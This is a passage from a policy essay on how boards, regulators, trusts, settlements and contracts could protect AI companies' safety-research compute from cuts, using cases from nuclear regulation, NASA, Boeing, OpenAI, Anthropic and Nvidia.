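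A board usually approves a budget once a year. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's safety team lost out in the quarterly rounds and was refused flex compute between them. A board could have approved the full 20 percent every year without changing either outcome.

A yearly total also lets managers delay most of the compute for safety work until the last quarter, because a shortfall doesn't violate the board's budget until the year ends on December 31.

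A committee could instead approve a minimum for each quarter and require its consent for anything lower. But directors can't manage daily chip schedules, because they may meet only a few times a year and a launch can run short of compute overnight. A workable rule might let managers borrow up to a tenth of the chips reserved for safety work for two weeks each quarter, about 1.5 percent of the quarter's hours on those chips, if they return the hours before the quarter ends. Anything larger would need the consent of one named director who can answer quickly. In an emergency, such as a security breach, managers could act first and tell the director within a day.

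Flex compute is harder to protect because nobody has promised it. The committee could compare how often managers grant requests from safety and from capability research. If managers approve 60 percent of capability requests and 10 percent of safety requests, they should have to explain the difference. They may have a good reason, such as the safety team having asked for large experiments at the busiest time of the quarter.

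### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, including controls run by the executives who would normally set the auditors' budget. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2024), the profession's international body, addresses this conflict in its revised standards. Under these standards, the board's audit committee discusses and approves the audit team's resource plan and budget, according to *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO.

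Managers may still comment, but Plante Moran (2024), another accounting firm, advises that they should do so without influencing or pressuring the head of internal audit. If that person reports to an executive on administrative matters, the board should stay in regular contact with them without executives present.

Plante Moran recommends that the board approve the year's audit plan as well as the budget. An AI company's directors could do the same by approving a list of planned safety work and the compute it needs. A manager who wanted to take a fifth of that compute would then have to say which experiments to drop.

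There is little evidence that the arrangement protects auditors' budgets. It determines who approves the amount but sets no minimum, so a board that approves a smaller budget every year complies. The institute's readiness checklist pairs new requirements with examples of evidence that a company meets them. Such evidence can show that a vote took place but not whether the auditors would have received less without it. Comparing companies might not answer that question either, because directors who care about audit are likely both to insist on approving the budget and to make it generous.

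An audit budget is also easier for a board to monitor than a compute budget, because much of it pays salaries, and directors can notice dismissals and vacancies between meetings.

### Britain's licence condition 36

At British nuclear sites, a regulator can stop a cut. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that the nuclear inspectorate added "condition 36" to every site licence in August 1999, after the industry had spent several years outsourcing work and reducing its staff.

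*LC 36*, an inspection guide from the current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reproduces the condition. A company must "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" to operate its site safely. It must also control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety, and grade such changes by their importance. If ONR tells the company to halt a change, the company can't resume it without ONR's consent.

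Under the condition, each company works out a "nuclear baseline", a description of the posts and skills it needs to manage nuclear safety, and judges proposed changes against it. The condition doesn't specify a budget or a number of staff. ONR tells its inspectors to check that the company has justified the baseline and hasn't just assumed that its existing structure is adequate. This makes the baseline a better starting point than last year's budget, which may have been too low.

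### How the regulator grades a cut

A company grades a change by the harm it could do if managers planned or executed it badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) says this grading should ignore any planned measures to reduce the harm. Otherwise, a manager could lower the grade of a risky cut by promising to train the remaining staff. Someone independent should challenge the grade, and the company should put borderline cases in the higher category.

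| Category | Possible harm to nuclear safety | ONR's example of a cut | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on and off the site | Large-scale downsizing of a function important to nuclear safety | ONR must agree |
| 2 | Significant, across much or all of a site | Significant reduction in a team with a health and safety role | ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on its agreement |
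| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | Small reduction in the size of a team | The company enters the change in a register, and ONR can call it in |
| 4 | Negligible | Reduction in a team with little or no health and safety role | The same as for category 3 |

If a power station wanted to cut a team of 20 safety analysts to 14, the manager would probably have to put the proposal in category 2, and would write a risk assessment covering both the smaller team and the transition. ONR thinks the assessment is often unlikely to be adequate unless the manager consults the affected staff, who know what their work demands. The assessment lists the "enablers" that must be in place before the change, such as a trained replacement for someone who is leaving. A senior person who understands the consequences then has to endorse the proposal, which may also need advice from the company's nuclear safety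 committee.

The company sends the proposal to ONR, which has 20 working days to decide whether to review it. If the cut goes ahead, the company watches for early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs. If the possible consequences are serious, it may need to keep the cut reversible for a while.

ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones and treats each separately. An AI company could easily do this. If a safety team had 6 percent of the company's compute and lost half a percentage point every quarter, it would have 3 percent after six quarters. Each cut might look minor compared with the quarter before, so a reviewer would have to compare the team's share with an earlier baseline.

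A compute review would have to be faster than ONR's, because a manager who needs chips for next week's launch can't wait twenty working days. A notice period is partly meant to cause such delays, but this one would also hold up sensible transfers. A company could keep the full period for lasting reductions in safety's share and let one director approve temporary loans of chips more quickly.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't normally inspect a company's finances. Its inspectors look instead for indirect signs that money is short, such as posts that stay empty, late maintenance and unfunded improvements. They then try to rule out other causes, such as a lack of qualified candidates. An AI company's directors could do the same by looking for delayed experiments and asking whether the safety team lacked chips, people or a good method.

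When a parent company or other outside body controls a licensed company's budget, ONR may ask to see the agreement between the two, although the licensed company remains responsible for safety. In related guidance, ONR expects a company's safety management document to make clear that its owners won't interfere unduly and will provide enough money. Parent control also matters for an AI developer like Google DeepMind, which is part of a larger company, because a promise by the developer's managers offers little protection if the parent controls the chips.

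### British Energy's staff cuts

British Energy, which ran most of the country's newer nuclear stations, was privatised in 1996. A minister told Parliament that it had shed just over 1,000 jobs by January 2000 (Hansard (2000)). The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, examined the company's procedures for managing the cuts in 1997 and early 1998. It found them generally acceptable but had questions about how the company applied them where staffing was already low.

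The inspectors returned in spring 1999. British Energy wanted to merge the central teams of its two operating subsidiaries, and the inspectorate refused to agree to the safety-related parts until it had finished an audit. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, later submitted the audit report to US regulators in a dispute over another plant.

The inspectors found that both subsidiaries had planned the cuts assuming there would be less work after privatisation. The workload at one hadn't fallen as expected, while at the other, planned work had fallen but far more unplanned work had come up. Both subsidiaries filled the gaps with contractors. At one subsidiary, some of these were employees who had just left under the cuts, and supervising contractors added to the remaining staff's work. That subsidiary also had no formal process for deciding the minimum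 skills it had to keep, and in several key areas it relied on a single expert.

The review procedure had weakened in practice. A requirement to provide a trained replacement before someone left became a requirement to "provide training", with no deadline. Managers approved some departures after the people had gone. The inspectors told both subsidiaries to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts of work were reliable and that their procedures would prevent harm to safety. The inspectors did not think the problems threatened the immediate safety of the stations.

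This is good evidence that an outside regulator can stop a cut, but the inspectors acted only after staffing in some areas had fallen too low. It is weaker evidence about condition 36, which came into force a few months after the audit visits. The case most directly tests the kind of internal review that the condition now requires, and that review failed while managers could relax its terms. At an AI company, a manager who borrows the safety team's chips and promises to return them "when capacity allows" has turned a firm condition into an open-ended one in the same way.

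### Who paid for safety at NASA

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and organisation as much as the foam, and examined how NASA had paid for its safety staff since the agency's early years.

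NASA's human spaceflight programme funded a reliability and quality office in the early 1960s, but the office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but they still depended on the programmes they oversaw for much of their money. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a headquarters safety office with enough staff and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety work elsewhere in the agency still depended on programmes and field centres for money.

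In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended that NASA fund its safety offices centrally. They found that the offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities whose safety they were supposed to check, and suggested that most of NASA's safety managers believed central funding would make them independent. Thirteen years later NASA still hadn't introduced it.

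The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the space shuttle's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade. NASA repeatedly took money from the programme to cover overspending on the International Space Station. In 1996 it also handed much of the shuttle's operation, including some safety oversight, to a contractor. NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risks. By 1999, after several close calls, another review team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

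Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared shuttles for launch, cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 percent after the contract took effect, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the engines and boosters, reduced its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, a fall of 72 percent, while inspections by its contractors fell by 44 percent. The investigators found that some of the remaining inspections were redundant while critical items went unchecked, so not every lost inspection made the shuttle less safe. They also said that these weaknesses in quality control had not contributed to the loss of Columbia.

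A shortage of staff can stop an organization from closing a known gap in its checks. About two years before Columbia's last launch, staff at Kennedy asked to add a final review of each main engine before its installation. Managers repeatedly refused because they had too few people, and NASA carried out an informal review instead. Kennedy's records were poor, so the investigators learned about many of its problems by interviewing staff. NASA recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections where an inspector could have rejected the work, and managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work.

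### Funding safety from headquarters

The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with the sole power to waive technical standards. Headquarters would fund this group directly, and the group would have no responsibility for the shuttle's cost or schedule. They also recommended that the headquarters safety office take direct control of the shuttle programme's safety staff and have its own resources.

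The investigators wanted to separate waivers from the schedule, and one decision they criticised shows why. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, tests showed that some of the rings attaching the booster rockets to the fuel tank could not withstand 1.4 times the greatest load NASA expected, as required. To keep to the launch schedule, the official chairing a meeting lowered the requirement to 1.25 times after a cursory briefing. An engineer whose salary came from headquarters might still have agreed, but would have had less to lose by refusing.

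Before flying again, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for both changes but didn't have to finish either. It then had to report its progress to Congress each year as part of the budget review. A critical assessment of the return-to-flight effort, published by *SpaceRef*, found that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to address before the next launch and had missed opportunities to deal with the deeper organisational problems that earlier investigations had also identified.

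In 2003 NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, funded by headquarters, to run independent tests and analysis. It introduced an independent technical authority before the shuttle returned to flight in 2005, then reorganised it the following year. Engineers at the field centres now exercise much of that authority, and NASA's rules require their funding to be independent of the programmes they check.

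Later practice didn't always match the design. In 2017 Congress's auditors found that some people in the office coordinating NASA's new moon rocket and crew capsule held technical authority for engineering or safety while also working for the programme in roles concerned with cost and schedule. Separate funding hadn't removed the conflict of interest, because the same people still had to answer for both.

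The NASA record is good evidence that safety offices are weak when the programmes they oversee pay for them, but headquarters funding might not have prevented the cuts of the 1990s. NASA's leaders were looking for savings under pressure from the White House and Congress, and they took money from the shuttle for the space station. They would also have set the budget of a safety office funded from headquarters. Central funding can protect a safety team from cuts by a programme manager, but not from cuts by the leaders who control the central budget.

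An AI company would face the same limit if it paid for safety compute from the chief executive's office. This would help protect the compute from a product manager who wanted the chips, but it would do little if the chief executive decided that the whole company had to concentrate on a launch.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it disbanded the Superalignment team. That September it made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter as chair. The committee oversees the company's safety and security practices and, with the rest of the board, can delay a model's release. OpenAI's description of the committee's role doesn't include approving a budget or a share of compute for safety work.

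The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the committee would belong to the nonprofit's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't sit on the business's board but may attend its meetings and see the information the board receives.

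None of these announced powers lets the committee approve the safety budget or block a cut in safety compute. The power to stop a release may still have some effect on compute, because the committee could hold back a model until staff had completed a set of tests, and OpenAI would have to provide the chips to run them. The committee has much less influence over research on models that don't exist yet, which was the Superalignment team's main work, because there is no release to delay.

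The undertakings also require the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. If a cut in safety compute came to a vote, a director would have to justify it without referring to profit, which might discourage some cuts. But OpenAI's mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and a director could argue that a better product serves that mission. The duty also helps only if the decision reaches the directors, and by Kahn's account it was executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests.

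### Anthropic's board, Trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. That vote also decides who fills the remaining board seats. Two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the board's chairperson.

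The filing's summary of these powers covers directors and votes, and mentions no right for the Trust, the board or the founders to approve or block changes in compute for safety work. But the board doesn't need a special right to reserve that decision for itself, because company law already lets it supervise management. Anthropic's directors could already require their consent for any cut. They could also give the decision to a committee made up only of directors chosen by the Trust, so that the executives competing for the chips would have no vote on it.

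How long such a rule would last depends partly on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trustees would have the least control over a safety budget while the founders are in charge and united. This may matter little if the founders want to protect safety work, as many of their public statements suggest, but the protection would then depend more on their intentions than on the Trust.

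Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees with that outlook might choose capable, honest directors who rarely ask how many chips the safety team received. A written rule requiring the directors' consent to cuts would at least bring the issue to their attention.

### Boards that lose their seats, lack information or agree with the cut

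The main objection to relying on a board is that it is a weak safeguard. Management may remove directors who refuse a cut or keep the board from learning about one, and directors may want the cut themselves.

OpenAI's history supports the first worry, since three of the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023 soon left the board. If only the board can approve cuts, a new board can still repeal that rule. The repeal would be slower and easier to see if the company had to announce any change to the rule and wait a few months before it took effect. British nuclear inspectors are in a stronger position because the companies they regulate don't appoint them.

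A lack of information is a more ordinary problem, as it was at British Energy and NASA. British Energy's records understated how much overtime its staff worked. NASA first told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation over a safety problem, but the investigators found a very different culture. In both cases outsiders learned the truth partly by talking to staff. A board committee that reads only management's quarterly report could miss similar problems, so its members should be able to question safety researchers privately and check a sample of refused requests against the compute logs.

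Better information doesn't help if the directors agree with the cut. British Energy's leaders wanted fewer staff, and BP's executives ordered the spending cuts that preceded the Texas City explosion. Requiring board approval would have stopped these plans only if the directors had disagreed with the executives, though it might have made them consider the effect on safety earlier.

British Energy is the only one of these cases in which someone clearly stopped a cut that management wanted. The government inspectors who stopped it had legal power over the company's licence, and the company needed their agreement for its merger. An AI company's directors are less independent than those inspectors, but they are better placed to stop a smaller and probably more common kind of cut, in which one executive takes chips from the safety team to meet a deadline and the rest of the board would have refused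 if asked.

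## Commitments that last for years: trusts, settlements and contracts

A board that protects the safety budget this year can still cut it next year. To bind future directors, a company has to either give an outsider a right over its later spending or hand over the money now.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who can release it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company | The company | Usually nobody |
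| Contract with an outside body | The company, until each payment is due | The company, on the contract's terms | The other party |
| Trust | A trustee | The trustee, for the stated purpose | A beneficiary, a regulator or, for a charity, the attorney general |
| Legal settlement | The company | The company | The authority that made the deal, sometimes through a court |

OpenAI's four-year compute promise was a public pledge. When AI companies buy compute, they sign contracts, and their suppliers can sue for payment. A company could give a research institute a similar contractual right to chip-hours. But the institute could agree to waive that right, and it might do so if it hoped the company would renew the contract.

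### How nuclear decommissioning trusts work

When a nuclear power station closes, its owner must spend years dismantling radioactive equipment with no income from the plant. If the owner has spent its savings or gone bankrupt, taxpayers might have to pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore makes owners show in advance that the money will be available, and most use a trust.

The minimum amount comes from a formula in the NRC's regulations. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common US type, it starts at $105 million in 1986 prices. Each year the owner multiplies that figure by

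0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and radioactive waste burial, as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial costs twelve times as much, the multiplier is 4.98 and the minimum is $523 million.

An owner can pay the whole amount at once. If it can charge its customers for decommissioning, it can build up the fund through yearly deposits instead. It may count future investment growth toward the required amount, but generally at no more than 2 percent a year above inflation. A fund with $400 million and twenty years left to grow therefore counts as $594 million, which is enough in this example.

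The trustee keeps the money apart from the reactor owner's other assets, because an owner in financial trouble could spend a reserve it held itself, and creditors could claim it. Owners that aren't regulated utilities can't manage the investments day to day, and their trustees can't buy shares in them or in other reactor owners. Before decommissioning starts, the trustee must generally give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any payment beyond routine expenses, and the NRC can object.

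The owner can use 3 percent of the minimum amount for planning. After the plant has closed and the NRC has had the owner's decommissioning report for 90 days, the owner can use another 20 percent. In the example, that makes about $120 million available. To use the rest, the owner must first submit a detailed cost estimate for the site.

Owners report their balances every two years, or every year once a plant is near closure or has closed. If a market crash cut the fund from $400 million to $300 million, the fund would count as only $446 million at closure, $77 million too little. The owner could correct this by depositing $52 million now, which would grow to cover the gap. It could also provide a guarantee from its parent company, or extend the plant's operating licence to give the fund more time to grow. NRC guidance generally allows two years for the correction, or up to five for regulated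 utilities, which may need permission to raise their rates. After the 2008 financial crisis, the NRC found apparent shortfalls at about a quarter of the country's 104 reactors.

The formula itself may set the minimum too low. In 2012 Congress's auditors compared its results with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors, and for five of them the formula gave only 57 to 76 percent of the expected cost. A trust protects the money it holds but can't make up the shortfall when the minimum is too low.

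### Exemptions for spent fuel

The NRC's minimum covers removing radioactivity from the site but not storing spent uranium fuel, which remains dangerous for thousands of years. The federal government was supposed to start collecting this fuel in 1998 but never did, so owners have to store and guard it themselves. They can ask the NRC for an exemption to pay for this from the decommissioning trust, which it grants if it expects enough money to remain for removing the radioactivity.

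Vermont fought one of these exemptions. Its only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, closed at the end of 2014, and in 2015 the NRC let the owner, Entergy, use the trust for spent fuel. The state feared that the cleanup would cost more than Entergy expected and that the trust would run out of money. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners rejected most of Vermont's challenge but ordered an assessment of the exemption's environmental effects.

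Entergy's side had a reasonable case, because spent fuel has to be stored safely and money not needed for the cleanup would otherwise go unused. But whether there is a surplus depends on a cost estimate that may be wrong, and the company that owns a closed plant may have few assets besides the trust. Courts have also ordered the federal government to compensate owners for storing the fuel. An owner that pays for storage from the trust and keeps the compensation has turned decommissioning money into its own.

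Two states negotiated protections that the NRC had not required. Massachusetts sued over the Pilgrim plant, and in a 2020 settlement the new owner, Holtec, agreed to keep at least $193 million in the trust until it had finished most of the work. New York's 2021 agreement on Indian Point requires Holtec to return half of the federal compensation to the trust.

An AI company with a trust for safety research would probably face similar requests. Managers might want to use the trust's money to monitor customers' requests, which is worthwhile safety work, but the company would have to pay for it anyway. The trust could permit this spending only from a proven surplus and require the company to repay the money if the surplus had been overestimated.

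### Boeing's $455 million

A legal settlement can require a company to spend money while leaving the company in control of that money. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive regulators about software on its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance, and it let Boeing report on its own progress. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

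That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality during three years of probation under an independent monitor. In December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. He objected to its use of diversity as a factor in choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in that choice, but not to the $455 million commitment.

A two-year non-prosecution agreement replaced the plea in May 2025. It kept the $455 million, dropped the guilty plea and probation, and replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant that Boeing would hire. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the criminal case at the government's request. He thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable but concluded he had no power to block it.

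The same sum was much less secure in the second deal. If Boeing had missed the spending requirement under the plea, a judge could have punished it for breaching probation, whereas under the replacement the Justice Department decides whether Boeing has complied and whether to prosecute if it hasn't.

It is also unclear how much the requirement added to Boeing's spending. Over three years, $455 million is about $152 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the company's 2024 revenue. The deal would add $52 million a year if Boeing had already planned to spend $100 million a year on eligible work, but nothing if it had planned to spend $160 million. Boeing had a strong reason to spend more even without the deal, because the Federal Aviation Administration had limited 737 MAX production after the blowout and demanded a plan to improve quality. Some of the spending that satisfied the regulator could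 presumably also count towards the $455 million.

A settlement with an AI company would need a maintenance-of-effort rule to avoid this problem. Settlements also usually come after something has gone wrong, so they can't be the main protection against a first disaster.

### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, promised British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years. This is one of the largest public pledges of compute for outside safety research. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together", according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

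The researchers will get computing capacity, not cash. British cloud companies that work with Nvidia will supply it, but Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reported that Nvidia had yet to choose the suppliers or settle the commercial terms. These terms matter because $50 million buys fewer hours at a cloud company's list price than at the discounted price a large customer could negotiate. A pledge that stated a price per hour, or a minimum number of hours, would prevent Nvidia from delivering less compute by pricing each hour higher.

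Most of the capacity is for the wider British research community. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) lists three recipients for the rest: BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford; SOFAIR, led by University College London; and Imperial College London. Nvidia has not announced how much each will get.

The pledge probably adds to these laboratories' resources. In June the British government had announced up to £60 million over six years for BOLD and SOFAIR, and Radar Digital reported that Nvidia's compute comes on top of that money. The government could still give less in the next round because the laboratories already have Nvidia's chips.

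How much the compute adds to safety research is less certain. BOLD works on AI that can learn and adapt, and SOFAIR works on new designs for open AI systems, so some of their work could make AI more capable. Nvidia says the compute is for the safety and security of AI agents, and the plans include testing threats in controlled environments. The plans also include work with two of Nvidia's own security products, OpenShell and Sentry. Testing them may be useful, but Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in those tests.

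When announced, Nvidia's pledge was closer to OpenAI's 2023 promise than to a trust. It is more specific than OpenAI's, with a yearly amount and an end date, and its recipients are outside the company and can complain if the compute doesn't arrive. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it a donation. Once Nvidia signs contracts with cloud companies, they can demand payment for the capacity it has ordered, but the researchers can demand that capacity only if Nvidia gives them the right to it, for example in a separate agreement with each university.

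### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, has pledged a hundred times as much as Nvidia but tied less of it to safety research. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment, and in March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* described the $1 billion as an early part of the $25 billion.

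The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest the $25 billion "over the coming years" in life sciences and "AI resilience". At $1 billion a year, that would take 25 years. The resilience programme covers protection against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The foundation could therefore spend all $25 billion as promised and put very little into keeping models under human control.

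Its grants so far are small beside the pledge but growing quickly:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Life sciences and curing diseases |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million | First AI resilience grants |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits |

The foundation reports the community grants in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). Zaremba gives the life sciences figure in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The resilience figure, which covers all four parts of the programme, is less well documented. It comes from Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which summarises a social media post by Sam Altman.

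By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The Chinese news site attributes these figures to the foundation's latest tax filing, but that filing covers 2025, so they probably come from somewhere else. If they are right, the foundation has already met its one-year pledge in approvals, though not yet in payments. Such a gap is normal for grants paid in instalments. A recipient with a signed agreement has a much better claim to the unpaid part of its grant than anyone has to the rest of the $25 billion.

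The foundation can afford the pledge on paper. Its filing valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this was OpenAI equity and rights to more OpenAI shares. The foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand.

Many decommissioning trusts can't hold this kind of investment. A reactor owner's shares would lose value just when the owner was least able to pay for the cleanup, and an AI company's shares might do the same after a serious accident. The foundation could reduce this risk by selling shares and putting the proceeds into a separate fund for safety research. Its directors would make that decision, and nine of the eleven also sit on the board of OpenAI's business, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*.

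As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for its mission, and state attorneys general can enforce this. But that mission is broad enough to cover medical research as well as safety research. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it is not subject to the US requirement that private foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion on assets of $167 billion.

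OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general contains a firmer but narrower obligation. It requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which also reports outside doubts about whether the foundation has done so. California would have to judge how much is adequate, whereas the Justice Department can check Boeing's $455 million against invoices. An advantage of California's standard is that the required amount should rise as the committee's work grows.

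### What a fixed sum buys as compute gets cheaper

Nvidia's pledge is in dollars, so the number of chip-hours it provides depends on their price. Suppose a chip-hour costs $3 in the first year and the price halves every two years. The table also shows the pledge as a share of a company's compute, assuming that share is 1 percent in the first year.

| Year | Price of a chip-hour | Chip-hours for $50 million | Share if the company's total doubles yearly | Share if it triples yearly |
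|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 16.7 million | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | $2.12 | 23.6 million | 0.71% | 0.47% |
| 3 | $1.50 | 33.3 million | 0.50% | 0.22% |
| 4 | $1.06 | 47.1 million | 0.35% | 0.10% |
| 5 | $0.75 | 66.7 million | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The researchers get four times as many hours in the fifth year as in the first. But if the company's compute triples every year, it will have grown 81-fold by then, and the researchers' share of it will have fallen to about a twentieth of what it was. Their share would avoid falling only if the company's compute grew by no more than 41 percent a year.

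British researchers could therefore run four times as many experiments on small models by the end of the pledge, but they would fall further behind each year if they needed to train models comparable to the companies' best.

Equal yearly payments also buy more of the compute in later years. More than a third of the hours in the table arrive in the final year, and only about a fifth in the first two. If safety knowledge gained early prevents more harm, as in Gan's model, Nvidia could do more good by spending some of the money planned for later years sooner.

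A trust could make such delays worse. If its money earned 4 percent a year while chip-hours fell in price at this rate, each year of waiting would increase the hours it could buy by 47 percent. A trustee who aimed to buy as many hours as possible would therefore keep waiting. Decommissioning trusts don't have this problem, because their work has a natural starting date and its cost has tended to rise. A compute trust would need a minimum yearly payout to prevent indefinite delay.

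A promise of 16.7 million hours a year would protect researchers against rising prices, but at the falling prices in the table it would cost Nvidia $141 million over five years instead of $250 million. Researchers would be safest with a contract that promised $50 million or 16.7 million hours each year, whichever was worth more.

### Compute without access to the newest models

Even a well-drafted commitment to supply outside researchers with chips for experiments does not give them access to a company's unreleased models, which may be the ones that most need testing.

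Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a new model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. The team can send questions to a public version of the model and read the answers. To look for the cause of any difference, the team may need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, to inspect its internal activity or train it further. The team may also need the company's records of how the model was trained. Nvidia can donate chips, but it can't supply the weights or training records of another company's model.

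One of the subjects that Nvidia's pledge covers is the security of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers can develop methods on these models and publish them for companies to use, and they are free to study questions that a company would rather avoid. But a method that detects deception in an open model may fail on a more capable one, and only someone with access to the more capable model can find out.

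A company could meet a generous pledge to universities while its own safety team, the only group allowed to study its newest model, didn't have enough chips, so money for outsiders should not count towards a minimum for internal safety work. A contract for outside research could also include access to models, for example by letting approved researchers work with an unreleased model on the company's premises for a set number of weeks.

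If a trust gave the internal team money to buy time on the company's own chips, the company would get the money back, and its managers could still say that no chips were free. The trust would do better to hold a right to particular chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers, so a trustee could hold the lease on one cluster and allow only safety jobs on it. The company could run its unreleased models there under its usual security rules but couldn't take over the cluster for a launch.

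### Fixing the amount without fixing the plan

The longer a commitment lasts, the more likely it is to pay for research that no longer matters. If a research plan has a 20 percent chance of becoming outdated each year, it has a 41 percent chance of still being up to date after four years. Decommissioning a nuclear reactor is much more predictable, because the owner already runs the reactor it will have to dismantle in, say, 2045.

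This is a good argument against fixing a list of projects for five years, but a weaker one against fixing the amount of compute. A company could commit the compute for five years and let researchers choose the projects each year. If a line of research failed, they could move its chips to other safety work but not to a product. The definition of safety work would also have to last five years, and it could go out of date. An outside panel could revise it, provided the managers who might gain from a looser definition had no vote.

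The amount may also turn out to be wrong. A company might promise its safety team a fifth of its compute, then find that the team can't use that much or needs a third. A rolling commitment would handle this better than a single five-year promise. Each year the company would add another year, so that the next four were always fixed. If it stopped adding years, the safety team would still have four years of compute, and everyone would know early that the company had changed its mind.

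But a company running out of money would still owe four years of compute that it might need to survive, so some directors would reasonably refuse to sign. A shorter commitment of perhaps two years would still cover eight quarterly budget rounds and most product launches that a manager could foresee.

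## Who can enforce an AI company's promise about safety resources

Suppose an AI company says, "We will devote 10 percent of our research compute to safety." Whether anyone can enforce this promise depends largely on where it appears. The table shows how US law treats it in six places.

| Where the sentence appears | Who can act | What they must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | The sentence was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order first, with fines for violating it; some states can fine at once |
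| Safety framework that California law requires | California's attorney general | The company did not comply with its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities filing | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The filing misled investors on something important, often knowingly | Damages for investors, or fines |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders | The company acted against its charter | A court order to comply |
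| Contract | The other party | The company broke the contract and caused a loss | Damages, or sometimes an order to perform |
| Statute with a 10 percent minimum | The authority that the statute names | Safety's share was below 10 percent | Whatever penalty the statute sets |

The last row is hypothetical. California, New York and the EU have laws on advanced AI, but none sets a minimum budget or share of compute for safety.

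### False statements and broken promises

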